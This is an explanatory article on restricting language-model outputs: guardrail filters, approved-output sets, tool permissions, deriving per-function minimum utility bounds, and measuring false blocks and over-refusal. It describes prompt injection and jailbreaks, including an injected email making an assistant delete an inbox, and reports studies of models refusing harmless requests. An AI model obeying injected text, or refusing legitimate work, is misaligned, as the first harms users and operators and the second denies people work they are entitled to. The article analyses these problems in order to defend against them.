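# How far to restrict a language model: setting minimum utility from system requirements

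## What it means to restrict a language model's outputs, and what that costs

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what follows the text it has received. Organisations use these models to answer customers, write code, search records and handle correspondence. A model without limits will also do things its deployer does not want, such as disclosing a confidential document, writing malicious code or sending a message that nobody approved. Deployers therefore impose restrictions, which are any limits on what the model may output or do.

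Restrictions make a language model less useful because they rarely block only misuse. A pharmacist and someone planning a poisoning may both ask which dose of a drug is fatal, and a rule against answering blocks both of them. A false block is a legitimate request that a restriction refuses, filters or interrupts. Stricter limits usually raise protection, which is how well the restricted system resists misuse, manipulation and leakage, but lower utility, which is how well it performs the functions its legitimate users need. A deployer therefore has to know how much utility the system can lose before it is no longer worth running.

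### The model as part of a system

A deployed model rarely works alone. *Position* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024), a paper on the limits of filtering what models write, describes a system in which users and models give instructions, tools such as a code interpreter or an email interface carry them out, and all of these may read or change files. In an office email assistant, for example, an employee types a request. The application adds its own standing instructions and perhaps the text of some messages, and the model writes a response. The application then shows that response to the employee or passes it to a tool that searches the calendar or sends mail. The same output can therefore be text for a person to read or a command for a tool to run, and these uses need different limits.

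Attackers reach such a system in two main ways, jailbreaks and prompt injection. A jailbreak is a user input that gets a model to produce what its restrictions forbid. Prompt injection is text in the model's input, often in a document it reads, that makes it act against its operator's or user's instructions. Glukhov and colleagues attribute much of the prompt injection problem to language models' inability to reliably tell data from instructions. A message in the inbox and a request from the employee, for example, both reach the model as text.

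### Where a deployer can set limits

The earliest point at which a developer can restrict a model's outputs is during training. After the initial training, the developer can train the model further on selected examples, or on people's ratings of its answers, until it tends to decline certain requests. Every product that uses the model then has this tendency, and an organisation that rents the model can seldom change this behaviour. The model doesn't always decline these requests, and researchers have repeatedly found inputs that get past the restriction.

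The system prompt is text that the application places before the user's message, such as an instruction to discuss only the employee's own mailbox. It is the easiest restriction to adjust, because a deployer can rewrite it in a minute, but the model doesn't always follow it. OpenAI's *How to use guardrails*, an undated developer guide whose examples run on an older model, GPT-4o mini, warns that models become easier to jailbreak as a conversation grows, because the added text dilutes the instructions.

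An input filter checks a request before the application returns the model's answer. The filter in OpenAI's guide is a second call to a language model, instructed to decide whether a question concerns cats or dogs. It runs in parallel with the main call to reduce delay. When a user asks about horses, the application discards the main answer and returns a fixed message. OpenAI cautions that such a filter has the same weaknesses as the main model, so a single prompt injection may defeat both.

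An output filter checks what the model has written. In the same guide, a further model call scores each answer from 1 to 5 for how far it recommends particular breeds, and the application blocks any answer that scores 3 or more. OpenAI expects a request for general advice to a new dog owner to pass, but the answer scores 3 and the user gets a refusal. The guide shows only the score, so the answer may have named a breed. But the user had asked for nothing the rules forbade, so this looks like a false block, and it occurred in a demonstration of only three questions.

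An approved-output set, by contrast, is a fixed list of the only outputs or templates the system may produce, so the deployer no longer has to anticipate every bad answer. The email assistant might be limited to forty approved sentences. Glukhov and colleagues accept the drawback that such a list also excludes many safe answers.

Tool permissions limit what the model can do, whatever it writes. If the assistant can draft messages but has no permission to send them, an injected instruction may still produce a harmful draft, but the draft goes out only if the employee sends it. This restriction adds a step to every email and makes functions such as automatic replies impossible.

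These restrictions differ in how reliably they work. Refusal training and a system prompt make some outputs less likely. A filter inspects each string and sometimes misjudges it. Ordinary software can enforce an approved-output set or a withheld permission exactly, without judging what a sentence means, but it also blocks legitimate users whose unusual needs fall outside those limits. Most deployments combine several restrictions, and a request must pass all of them, so their false blocks add up.

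### The permissible set

A formal definition makes it easier to see what a filter does and where its errors come from. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, proposed one, and kept it in the version they revised for the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning. Their word for the practice is censorship. Let Σ be the set of tokens, the words and word fragments from which a model builds text, and let Σ\* be the set of all strings that those tokens can form. The provider chooses a set P of permissible strings within Σ\*. The mechanism is then a function f:

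f(x) = x, if x is in P
f(x) = x′, otherwise, where x′ is also in P

If the model's output is permissible, the mechanism passes it on unchanged. Otherwise, it substitutes a permissible string, such as "I am unable to answer". In the revised version, a provider can apply f to inputs as well as outputs, with a different P for each.

The definition covers filters and approved-output sets. It can also cover the commands a model sends to a tool, since those are strings. It excludes refusal training because the authors are concerned with mechanisms other than the model. They also exclude methods that inspect the model's internal computations because, they argue, such methods offer no clear guarantee.

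By construction, f never lets an impermissible string through. The difficulty is in choosing the permissible set P and deciding whether a given x belongs to it, and either step can cause a false block. A deployer may draw P too narrowly, so that f works as intended but still refuses something users need. Or P may be right, but the classifier that stands in for it may misclassify x. A better classifier reduces only the second kind of error.

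### Rules about meaning and rules about form

Glukhov and colleagues distinguish two ways of defining P. A semantic rule restricts what a string means, for example by forbidding explanations of how to carry out a harmful activity. A syntactic rule restricts the string itself, for example by forbidding any slur from a given list.

Software can check a rule about form quickly and with certainty, because the pattern is either there or not. But deployers rarely care about the pattern itself, and text that satisfies every rule about form can still be unacceptable in meaning. For example, a misspelt slur gets past a list of banned words and still insults its target. The same list can also block acceptable text, as when a moderator asks for a summary of an abusive message and gets a refusal because the summary quotes it.

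Most providers use rules about meaning because these state what the deployer wants. A person or, more usually, another language model must then interpret the text, and will sometimes block acceptable outputs and allow forbidden ones. Better classifiers would reduce those errors, but Glukhov and colleagues prove that, under stated assumptions about what the model and the user can do, no output filter can enforce a rule about meaning. An approved-output set avoids interpretation because it is a rule about form. It is the strictest such rule, since it specifies which strings are allowed, while a list of banned words specifies only what a string may not contain.

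### Blocking everything and blocking nothing

Suppose that P contains only the string "I am unable to answer", so every output becomes that string. The model can't disclose information, insult anyone or give dangerous instructions, and if it also has no tools, protection is complete. But the model is useless, because a reply that never changes gives the user no information. Glukhov and colleagues note that an output filter must therefore permit at least two different strings for the model to have any use.

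If P is the whole of Σ\*, the mechanism returns whatever the model writes. It blocks no legitimate request, but every attack that gets the model to comply succeeds. Utility is at its maximum only while nobody attacks, because an attack can also harm the legitimate user, as when an assistant deletes the user's inbox because an incoming message contained an instruction to do so.

OpenAI's breed filter scores answers from 1 to 5. A threshold of 1 would block every answer, and a threshold of 6 would block none. Each threshold in between is an operating point, a setting that yields a particular level of utility and protection. OpenAI describes the choice as a trade-off between wrongful blocks, which annoy customers and make the assistant seem less helpful, and missed violations, which can do lasting harm to the business. It advises measuring both kinds of error on a test set and weighing the harm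 each does. For jailbreaks it suggests a very low threshold. Weighing the two harms does not by itself determine how low the threshold can go before the assistant is no longer worth offering.

### Older answers from computer security

Designers of shared computers faced the same difficulty half a century ago. Saltzer and Schroeder surveyed the field in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* in 1975, when many users had begun to store information on the same machine. Some of the systems they described could not keep a determined user from any stored information. Others isolated users completely, as if each had a private computer. Much of the paper concerns the harder task between the two, which is to let users share what they need to in a controlled way.

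Three of their eight design principles are directly relevant to language models. Least privilege requires every program and user to operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". This sets a minimum as well as a maximum, because a program without enough privilege to finish the job also violates the principle, though people usually cite it as a reason to take permissions away.

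Under a second principle, fail-safe defaults, designers list what is permitted and refuse the rest. Saltzer and Schroeder argue that this makes mistakes easier to notice, because a mistake in a list of permissions tends to cause a wrongful refusal, which somebody soon notices, while a mistake in a list of prohibitions tends to cause wrongful access, which may go unnoticed in normal use. This argument favours approved-output sets over lists of banned content. It is weaker for a public chatbot than for a shared computer, because a colleague who cannot open a file complains to the administrator, but a member of the public who gets a refusal may leave without reporting it.

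They also ask for psychological acceptability, meaning interfaces easy enough that users routinely apply the protection correctly. Whitten and Tygar (1999), in *Why Johnny Can't Encrypt*, tested this with PGP 5.0, an email encryption program whose interface was good by general standards. They gave novices 90 minutes to sign and encrypt a message, and most failed. Sasse and Rashid (2021), in *Human Factors*, a chapter of a reference work on cyber security, report that less than 0.1% of emails were encrypted end to end more than twenty years after the tools appeared.

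Sasse and Rashid also explain why people bend security rules. Staff often have to choose between following the rule and getting their work done, and most choose the work because their organisation also puts work first. Employees routinely bypassed password policies that security experts had agreed on. This evidence concerns passwords and encryption, but it is a plausible inference that the same applies to language models. An employee whose approved assistant refuses ordinary tasks can paste the same documents into a public chatbot, where the employer's restrictions do not apply. If that happens, the strict setting has reduced protection as well as utility.

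### The minimum utility bound

The minimum utility bound is the lowest measured performance on a required function at which the system is still worth deploying. A system with several required functions has a bound for each. The deployer looks for the most protective setting that meets every bound.

A deployer could instead assign weights to utility and protection and pick the setting with the highest weighted total, but this can favour a useless system. Suppose both are measured from 0 to 1, and a cautious deployer gives protection a weight of 0.8 and utility 0.2. A workable setting with utility 0.9 and protection 0.7 scores 0.74, while a system that refuses everything, with utility 0 and protection 1, scores 0.80. The deployer can lower the weight on protection until the workable setting scores higher, but must first decide which settings are workable, and that decision already sets the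 minimum utility. Averaging utility across functions has a similar defect, because an email assistant that finds every message but can never summarise one may still have a respectable average.

Setting a minimum utility and then maximising protection is also more practical than the reverse, because utility is much easier to test. A deployer can check before launch whether an assistant meets the minimum, for example by testing whether it can schedule a meeting. Saltzer and Schroeder call preventing all unauthorised use a negative requirement, which is hard to prove because one would have to show that every possible threat had been anticipated, and a measurement of protection covers only the attacks that somebody thought to try.

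A deployer who treats utility strictly as a constraint places no value on performance above the bound, and so would give up a good deal of usefulness for a trivial gain in protection. A deployer who objects to that result has probably set the bound too low. Even the strictest setting that meets the bound may leave a severe vulnerability, a weakness whose exploitation would cause harm that the deployer has declared unacceptable. The deployer must then redesign the system or decide not to run it.

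## Deriving the minimum utility bound from system requirements

A deployer cannot look up a minimum utility bound, because it depends on what a particular system is for. The bound has to come from the system's requirements, the written statements of what the system must do and how well. The derivation has five steps:

1. List the functions that users need, described by what the user gets.
2. Separate required functions from desirable ones. A function is required if the deployer would rather not run the system than run it without that function.
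3. For each required function, name the outputs it must produce, the data it must read and the tools it must use.
4. State what a failure costs and who bears the cost.
5. Set a measurable minimum for each required function, including the longest acceptable delay and the highest acceptable price.

All of this should happen before anyone tests a restriction, because a deployer who has already seen a filter's results will be tempted to choose a minimum that the filter meets. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026), a paper on testing applications built on language models, similarly recommends that developers who use a model to grade other models' outputs decide beforehand how closely its grades must agree with human ones, for example with a correlation above 0.7.

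### The email assistant's requirements

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser et al., 2025) describes an assistant that finds information in a user's email and calendar and acts on the user's behalf. A user might ask it for a project's current status, or tell it to notify regular collaborators about a holiday. Suppose a consulting firm wants such an assistant to search, summarise, draft and schedule.

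The firm has to word each function precisely, because a vague one is too easy to satisfy. A keyword search box satisfies "search the mailbox" but not "find the messages about a project, including those that never name it", which is the function the firm wants a language model for. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues discuss a similar case, a file assistant that can run only hard-coded commands. This design stops prompt injection but mostly loses the ability to find files from a loose description, a loss that a firm requiring only "file search" would not notice.

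The firm would also like the assistant to send messages without review, but doesn't require it because staff can press the send button themselves. This could change with a different interface. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider reviewing each action a fairly light burden in a desktop application and potentially a much heavier one by voice. A company whose technicians use the assistant while driving might reasonably require unreviewed sending, and would then have a harder security problem.

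The table sets out the four required functions. The figures are illustrative, and the firm also caps the price at 25 pence per request.

| Function | Outputs, data and tools | Cost of failure | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | List of messages; the employee's own mailbox; read-only search | Employee acts on incomplete information | 97% of searches return every message needed, within 10 seconds |
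| Summarise | Free text; the messages found; no further tools | Wrong account of a project reaches a client | 95% of summaries contain no material error, within 20 seconds |
| Draft | Free text; the current thread and messages the employee selects; saving to the drafts folder | Employee wastes a few minutes | 50% of drafts are usable after light editing, within 30 seconds |
| Schedule | Date, time and attendees; staff calendars; an invitation for the employee to confirm | Someone misses a meeting | 97% of invitations are correct, within 10 seconds |

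Naming the tools gives the firm some protection without losing any required utility. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues list deleting important emails among an attacker's possible goals. None of the four functions deletes anything, so the firm can withhold that permission. The outputs column shows where strict limits could work. A template can hold a date, a time and a list of names, but a fixed list of approved sentences could not summarise an unfamiliar project.

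### From the cost of failure to a number

The firm can calculate some of these minimums by measuring gains and losses in working time. Let G be the minutes that a successful request saves, L the minutes that a failed request wastes, and c the price of a request, converted into minutes of pay. If a share p of requests succeeds, the function pays for itself when

pG − (1 − p)L ≥ c, or equivalently p ≥ (L + c) / (G + L).

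An employee needs six minutes to write a typical reply but only two to read and correct a good draft, so a good draft saves four minutes. A useless draft wastes two. Each draft also costs 25 pence, or half a minute of pay at £30 an hour, so at least (2 + 0.5) / (4 + 2), or 42%, of drafts must be usable for the firm to break even. If a safety check delays every draft by half a minute, the saving falls to 3.5 minutes, the waste rises to 2.5, and the minimum becomes 50%. The firm should therefore set the longest acceptable delay first, then calculate the minimum share of usable drafts at that delay.

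Search needs a much higher minimum because its failures can go unnoticed. Suppose a search takes three minutes by hand and half a minute with the assistant, so a success saves 2.5 minutes. An employee who doesn't know that a message is missing may act on incomplete information and spend an hour fixing the resulting mistakes. A failure then loses 60.5 minutes, and the minimum is 60.5 / (2.5 + 60.5), or 96%. The hour is a rough guess, but halving it lowers the minimum only to 92%.

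A restriction that openly refuses some searches does much less harm than one that silently removes messages from the results, because an employee who gets a refusal loses half a minute and knows to search by hand. The firm should therefore count the two kinds of failure separately.

This calculation finds only the break-even point, below which a function wastes more time than it saves. Staff may abandon a drafting tool well before its utility falls that low, and the firm can set a higher minimum if it expects them to. Some losses, such as a client's trust, can't be convincingly converted into minutes, so the firm would have to set the minimums for summaries and invitations largely by judgement, and should write down its reasons.

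### Why each function needs its own minimum

Suppose that scheduling accounts for 2% of requests. A new restriction on invitations lets the assistant answer only 20% of these, while every other request succeeds. Average utility is then

0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 0.20 = 0.984.

Scheduling has collapsed even though the average is 98.4%. Raising the required average would not solve the problem. Even if scheduling failed every time, the average would still be 98%, so only a threshold above 98% could detect the loss. Such a threshold would also reject settings that reduce every function's performance by a harmless 3%.

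Published tests of restrictions show uneven losses of this kind. *MAS-Guard* (2026) compares defences for systems of several cooperating agents, which are language models that use tools to carry out tasks. With a defence called Delimiter, average utility over six benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) fell from 50.0% to 45.1%. On the TAMAS benchmark, utility fell from 18.7% to 11.8%, a loss of more than a third, while on ACLArena it rose from 80.8% to 82.8%, well within the margin of error. A benchmark is not the same as a function that users need, but a deployer whose work resembled TAMAS would learn little from the average.

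How often a function is used is also a poor guide to its importance. *The NFR Framework in Action*, a textbook chapter on designing software around qualities such as security and speed, distinguishes critical goals, which are vital to the organisation's success, from dominant ones, which account for much of its workload. An average weighted by the number of requests mainly reflects the dominant functions, so it can stay high even when a critical one fails. In the chapter's example of a credit card system, the organisation may prioritise cancelling stolen cards quickly, although cancellations are presumably rarer than purchases.

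A deployer could keep dividing functions, for instance by separating scheduling with colleagues from scheduling with clients. This is worthwhile when failures in the parts would differ in severity or affect different people. If client meetings bring in the firm's revenue and internal meetings can wait a day, each needs its own minimum.

### How false blocks compound over a long task

A minimum for a whole task implies a much stricter limit on each step. To arrange a meeting for a dozen people, an assistant may have to read many calendars and messages, and a filter may check every step. Let p now be the chance that the filter wrongly blocks a step, and let the task have n steps. If blocks occur independently and a single block ends the task, the chance of finishing is

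(1 − p)ⁿ.

If each step has a 1% false block rate, a 50-step task has a 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60%, chance of finishing without a block. For the task to finish without a block 95% of the time, the rate must be no higher than 1 − 0.95^(1/50), or about 0.1% per step.

| Steps in the task | Tasks finished at 1% per step | Tasks finished at 0.1% per step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 99.9% |
| 10 | 90% | 99% |
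| 50 | 61% | 95% |
| 200 | 13% | 82% |

A filter that seems harmless in a chatbot can therefore make a long task impractical. Adding filters has the same effect as adding steps. Two independent filters that each wrongly block 1% of steps would leave only 37% of 50-step tasks unblocked.

The completion rate depends heavily on whether false blocks are independent. Suppose each step still has a 1% chance of a false block, but the blocks all fall on the same tasks. One task in a hundred is then blocked at every step, and the other 99% finish. If instead no task meets more than one block, only half of all tasks finish. Real filters probably fall between independence and complete clustering, because a filter that blocks a topic once is likely to block it again. Clustering raises the completion rate, but it may leave a few employees, such as those who handle legal disputes, with an assistant that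 almost never works.

The formula also assumes that the assistant cannot recover from a block. If it works around half of its blocks, the effective rate falls to 0.5% and about 78% of 50-step tasks finish. The deployer should therefore use the formula to set a provisional limit per step, and set the actual minimum on the session completion rate (SCR), the share of legitimate sessions finished without any block. Where recovery is common, the deployer should also record how many tasks finish despite a block.

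### Recording conflicts between requirements

Once the firm has minimums for its functions, some of them will conflict with its security requirements. Software engineers have long expected such conflicts. Mairiza, Zowghi and Nurmuliani cite Egyed and Boehm's two-year analysis of several projects, in which between 40% and 60% of requirements were in conflict. They also list security against usability as a typical trade-off.

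A goal model is a diagram that records such conflicts. *The NFR Framework in Action* uses softgoals for qualities such as "secure accounts", which have no clear test of success. The developer breaks each softgoal into more specific ones, adds possible design choices, and draws links to show whether each choice helps or hurts each goal. The developer also records the reasons for each decision, so later readers can see, for example, why the design gave up some speed for security.

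*From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (Yu, 2026) applies a related notation, i\*, to language model agents. Links range from a double plus for strong help to a double minus for strong harm. A prompt guard, which scans inputs for signs of prompt injection, gets a double plus for security and a minus for usability because it risks false positives. A sandbox, which limits the files, commands and websites an agent can reach, gets a double plus for security and a minus for capability. For the email assistant, the firm would draw the minus link from the prompt guard to search and summarising in particular, because these functions read messages from strangers.

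These links are judgements, and Yu acknowledges that another analyst might draw the model differently. A minus also doesn't show the size of an effect. It could stand for a false block rate of 0.1% or 10%, and determining which is tolerable requires a measured minimum for each function.

More formal work defines the exact conditions under which two goals conflict. *ACoRe* (2023), which proposes a method for resolving conflicts automatically, gives the example of a mine pump that must run when the water is high and stop when methane is present. The goals conflict only when the water is high and methane is present, a combination engineers call a boundary condition. Engineers identify such conditions, rank them by likelihood and severity, and then look for a remedy.

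The same analysis can narrow a restriction on the email assistant. The assistant should answer a sender's question from the employee's recent emails and keep confidential information inside the firm. These goals conflict only when the sender is an outsider and the answer is confidential. A rule that blocks all replies to outsiders would also block replies that contain nothing confidential, and would make drafting useless for client work.

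The wording of the firm's security requirements also affects how much they reduce utility. *Mitigating Risks in Software Development through Effective Requirements Engineering* (2023) cites advice from Firesmith, a requirements specialist, to state the protection a system must provide and leave the mechanism open. For example, the firm could require that no confidential document leave the firm without an employee's approval. If it instead required a classifier to screen every output, it would commit itself to the classifier's false blocks before anyone had considered an alternative.

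Software can often check a security or safety requirement exactly. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) examined each requirement in the agent policies of three benchmarks and found that ordinary software checks could enforce 74% of the security and safety requirements. Many needed only a simple check on the commands an agent sends to a tool. The share ranged from 17 of 18 requirements in one benchmark to 34 of 57 in another, whose policy a language model had written. These figures count every requirement equally, so the rest may include the ones that matter most. Still, a deployer should look for an exact check before accepting a probabilistic filter.

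### What the law and standards require

The European Union's AI Act requires a similar procedure for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. An email assistant would not usually count as high-risk, but one that ranked job applications probably would.

According to the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 9* page, the Act's risk management rules require providers to assess the risks of using the system for its intended purpose and under "conditions of reasonably foreseeable misuse". Providers must reduce those risks until the remaining risk is acceptable. Before the system goes on the market, they must also test it against predefined metrics and probabilistic thresholds that suit its intended purpose. This is close to setting a minimum utility before testing a restriction.

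Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity", according to the European Commission's *Article 15* page. The instructions for use must state the level of accuracy and how the provider measured it. The systems must also resist outsiders' attempts to exploit their weaknesses.

Neither article gives a number. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal problems and shortcomings in the Act's provisions on robustness and cybersecurity, including Article 15. The "appropriate balance" mentioned in Article 9 concerns how providers combine the measures that fulfil the Act's requirements, and does not allow them to accept an unacceptable risk because the system is useful.

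These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, set new dates in July 2026. The high-risk rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to systems covered by the product legislation in Annex I. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

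The main reference in the United States is the National Institute of Standards and Technology's voluntary *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023). It asks organisations to document a system's intended purposes and their own tolerance for risk, then decide whether the system achieves those purposes and whether deployment should proceed. It does not prescribe how much risk to tolerate.

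NIST is revising the framework, partly because the White House told it to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change. ABA Banking Journal's *ABA, associations ask administration to retain AI risk management framework* (2026) reports that banking and software associations asked the government in February 2026 to keep the framework voluntary and non-prescriptive. NIST has also drafted a four-stage method for organisations to build evaluations around their own objectives. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) gives 6 October 2026 as the deadline for comments. A deployer can use any of these documents to organise the derivation, but must supply the figures itself.

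### Who sets the minimum

Several parties have a claim to set the bound, and they want different things. Yu's goal models separate the user, who depends on an agent to get tasks done, from the operator, who depends on it for security, monitoring, cost control and compliance. In the consulting firm, employees know which functions they need and how a failed search affects them, while the security team knows which leaks would be disastrous. A leak would also harm clients whose messages are in the mailbox, but they usually have no say in the bound.

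Whoever writes the requirements has considerable power over the result. *The NFR Framework in Action* stresses that the developer decides which softgoals to include in the model and how far to refine them. Under the AI Act, the provider determines the intended purpose, and the testing thresholds follow from it. A company that buys a finished system may therefore inherit a purpose set by the provider.

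In the consulting firm, employees could sensibly state which functions they need and the consequences of failure, while the security team states which harms are unacceptable. A manager responsible for both lost work and leaks can then approve the minimums. If the security team set them alone, it would have little reason to preserve functions whose loss doesn't affect it, whereas the sales department would tend to favor those functions over security.

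This power also makes it easy for a deployer to excuse weak protection. A vendor that wants to advertise unreviewed sending can call it a required function, show that every strong restriction breaks it, and then cite the minimum utility bound to present the remaining weakness as unavoidable, even though it results from a commercial choice.

Requiring a justification for each function makes this harder. A reviewer can ask who needs unreviewed sending, how often, and what happens without it. Firesmith's advice about security requirements also applies here, because "the assistant must send without review" describes a mechanism. The need may be for clients to receive an answer within one working day, which can be met if the assistant drafts replies and staff press send. *Mitigating Risks in Software Development through Effective Requirements Engineering* recommends basing such decisions on the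 stakeholders' agreed priorities and the assessed risk, and recording the reasons. A later reviewer can then compare the claimed need with actual use and, if staff sent only three unreviewed messages in six months, conclude that the function was not required.

Review works better for functions that employees already perform by hand, such as searching and scheduling, because a reviewer can check how often they do it and how long it takes. Nobody has this data for a new function, so the reviewer may have to rely on the vendor's forecast. Review also achieves little if the reviewer reports to the person who wants the product launched. The objection is therefore sound when a deployer sets the bound in private, but much weaker when an independent reviewer can examine and revise it.

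Exaggerating the requirements has limited effect even when it succeeds, because calling a function required does not make a severe vulnerability acceptable. The law sometimes sets a minimum level of protection as well. From 2 December 2026, the Digital Omnibus will prohibit providers from placing a system on the EU market without reasonable and adequate safeguards if sexual images of children, or intimate images of people who have not consented, are a foreseeable and reproducible output. A provider cannot avoid this ban by listing image editing as a required function.

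## Measuring lost utility and remaining protection

After setting a minimum for each function, the consulting firm has to test what each proposed restriction does to its email assistant. It should measure lost utility on employees' ordinary requests and protection on attackers' attempts, because the employees who lose utility are mostly not the people the restriction is meant to stop. Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues, who work for the AI security company Lakera, designed a test of defences around this separation in *Gandalf the Red* (2025) and released the 279,000 attacks they collected with it.

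### Requests from the system's own use

The measured loss of utility can vary several times over depending on the test prompts. Pfister and colleagues ran two sets of harmless prompts through the same defences. One was a random sample of 1,000 prompts from a public collection of chatbot conversations, and the other was 60 prompts they wrote to resemble attacks, including a request for good ways to protect a password. One defence blocked any message that contained "password" or "secret". With GPT-4 as the model, it wrongly blocked 3.4% of the ordinary prompts and 26.3% of those written to resemble attacks. An IT help desk that gets many questions about passwords would badly underestimate how many legitimate requests this defence blocks if it tested only ordinary prompts.

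The consulting firm should therefore test with requests from its own staff. If the assistant is already running, the firm can take them from its logs. But if the assistant already has strict limits, the logs are misleading because people stop asking for things it refuses. If the firm can tolerate the risk, it can avoid this problem with a short trial in which the filter lets everything through but records what it would have blocked. Before launch, employees can repeat searches and drafts they did by hand last month. Someone also has to check that the requests are legitimate, since blocking a bad request is not a loss of utility.

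A random sample will contain very few requests for rare functions. If scheduling makes up 2% of use, a sample of 1,000 requests has about 20 scheduling requests, which is too few to test whether that function meets its minimum. The firm should sample each required function separately.

### False blocks and completed sessions

The simplest measure of lost utility is the false-block rate, the share of legitimate requests that the restriction blocks. The session completion rate (SCR), the share of legitimate sessions finished without any block, also depends on how long the sessions are and whether the false blocks cluster in a few of them. Most of the harmless sessions that Pfister and colleagues tested contained a single prompt, so their SCR figures are one minus the false-block rate, and a deployment with long sessions could have a lower SCR.

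An application can log each block made by a filter, but a refusal by the model itself is ordinary text and is harder to count. Pfister and colleagues identified refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry", which misses refusals worded in unusual ways. They also excluded prompts that the undefended model refused, so that they counted only the blocks their defences caused. This works for choosing between defences, but checking a minimum requires counting the excluded refusals too, because an employee loses the same half minute whether a refusal comes from the firm's filter or the model's original training.

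### Answers that get worse without a refusal

A restriction can also reduce utility without blocking anything. Pfister and colleagues sent the same harmless requests to models with and without defensive system prompts and compared the answers. Their long system prompt told the model in detail to protect a password and gave examples of requests to accept and reject. With GPT-4, it blocked only 0.2% of ordinary requests, but the median answer was 85% as long as the undefended model's. With a one-sentence instruction to keep the password secret, the median was 98%. Under the long system prompt, GPT-4o refused none of the harmless requests, but its answers were about 11% shorter.

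The content of the answers changed too. The researchers measured this with cosine similarity, which compares numerical representations of two texts and is close to 1 when their meanings are close. For GPT-4, the median similarity to the answers it gave without a defense was 0.96 with the short instruction and 0.93 with the long prompt.

A shorter answer is not necessarily worse, and some users would prefer it. Length and similarity show that a system prompt has changed the answers, but a person still has to judge whether the change matters. Some changes in this experiment clearly mattered. GPT-4 included the secret word in 1.8% of its answers to harmless prompts with no defence, and in 5.0% with the long prompt. It no longer announced the password, but it used the word in ordinary sentences. In one answer, a model that was supposed to protect the word "impeccable" praised a band's impeccable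 musicianship.

*Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) classifies partial refusals and overly cautious replies as pseudo-compliance rather than real compliance. A search for stock refusal phrases would miss many of these replies. Kim and Kim had a language model sort the answers and checked its decisions against human ones. The two agreed well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

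The most reliable test is whether the function still meets its own minimum, which already defines a good result. The consulting firm requires that at least 50% of drafts be usable after light editing. Suppose that 60% are usable without any restriction. With a strict system prompt, the model refuses 20 of 1,000 requests and writes 980 cautious drafts, of which 48% are usable. The false-block rate is only 2%, but the assistant has produced usable drafts for about 47% of requests, which is below the minimum.

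### Benchmarks of over-refusal

Over-refusal is a model's tendency to refuse harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Two benchmarks established the usual way to measure it. XSTest (2024) consists of 250 safe prompts written by hand, and it found that models refused mainly because they reacted to particular words. A question about how to kill a Python process, for example, contains an alarming verb but is about a computer program. OR-Bench (2025) uses automated rewriting to produce 80,000 benign prompts that seem toxic, in ten categories.

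Later work has found that refusal rates vary greatly between models. Yuan, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Over-Refusal*, wrote 340 safe prompts of 12 types and judged the models' answers by hand. DeepSeek-R1 fully or partly refused 3.9% of them and Llama 3.3 refused 5.4%, while DeepSeek-Coder refused 21.1% and Qwen2-VL 27.4%. (The paper's text gives 57.2% for Qwen2-VL, which appears to be its rate for role-play prompts alone.) The models that refused the fewest safe prompts also refused fewer unsafe ones. DeepSeek-R1 refused 81.3% of the unsafe prompts and Qwen2-VL 90.9%.

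Training experiments show a similar link. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained three models on 20,000 ordinary examples and 1,000 harmful prompts paired with refusals. As training went on, the models refused more harmful prompts and more harmless lookalikes. By the end, the two larger models refused over 90% of the harmful prompts and over 20% of the lookalikes. The researchers attribute this to the models representing the two kinds of prompt very similarly, so that training a model to refuse one also changes its response to the other.

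However, this trade-off depends partly on training, so a high false-block rate may simply mean that the developer trained the model badly. Kim and Kim changed only the form of the refusals in the training data. Llama 3.1 8B properly answered 39% of the safe prompts in XSTest when trained on the usual form, a stock apology followed by a reason, and 71% when trained on the reasons alone. Its compliance with harmful prompts stayed at 2% on one test set and rose from 2% to 6% on another. The gain in utility was large and the loss of protection small, though a deployer worried about the second kind of prompt might not accept that loss.

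### What a benchmark misses about a deployment

A general benchmark score poorly predicts how a model will perform in a particular job. In *No for Some, Yes for Others*, Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025) gave 16 open models three classification tasks, usually after telling the model to answer as a person of a certain race, religion, gender or disability status. On average, the models wrongly refused 1.4% of the time when judging whether one sentence follows from another, 5.6% when rating politeness, and 14.7% when rating how offensive a text is. Refusal rates on the last task ranged from 0% to 87% across models, and without two Llama 2 models the 14.7% average falls to about 5%. A company that moderates comments would learn little from a model's score on logic problems, or from an average across models it does not use.

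A newer version of a model can refuse more than an older one. In the same study, Gemma 7B wrongly refused 0.2% of the offensiveness ratings, and the later Gemma 2 9B refused 13.2%, so a deployer has to repeat the measurement whenever the model changes.

Most benchmarks also send one isolated prompt at a time. Yuan and colleagues tested conversations as well, using 30 scenarios of 20 prompts each, such as a sociology student debating controversial questions. DeepSeek-R1 fully complied with a little over 60% of these prompts on average, and Qwen2-VL refused about 70%. Both did much worse than on single prompts. The longer format is only part of the reason. The prompts were also harder, because most would be unsafe outside their scenario. But many professional requests depend on context in the same way. For example, an employee's question about how someone hid a payment may look suspicious alone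 but normal halfway through a thread about a fraud investigation.

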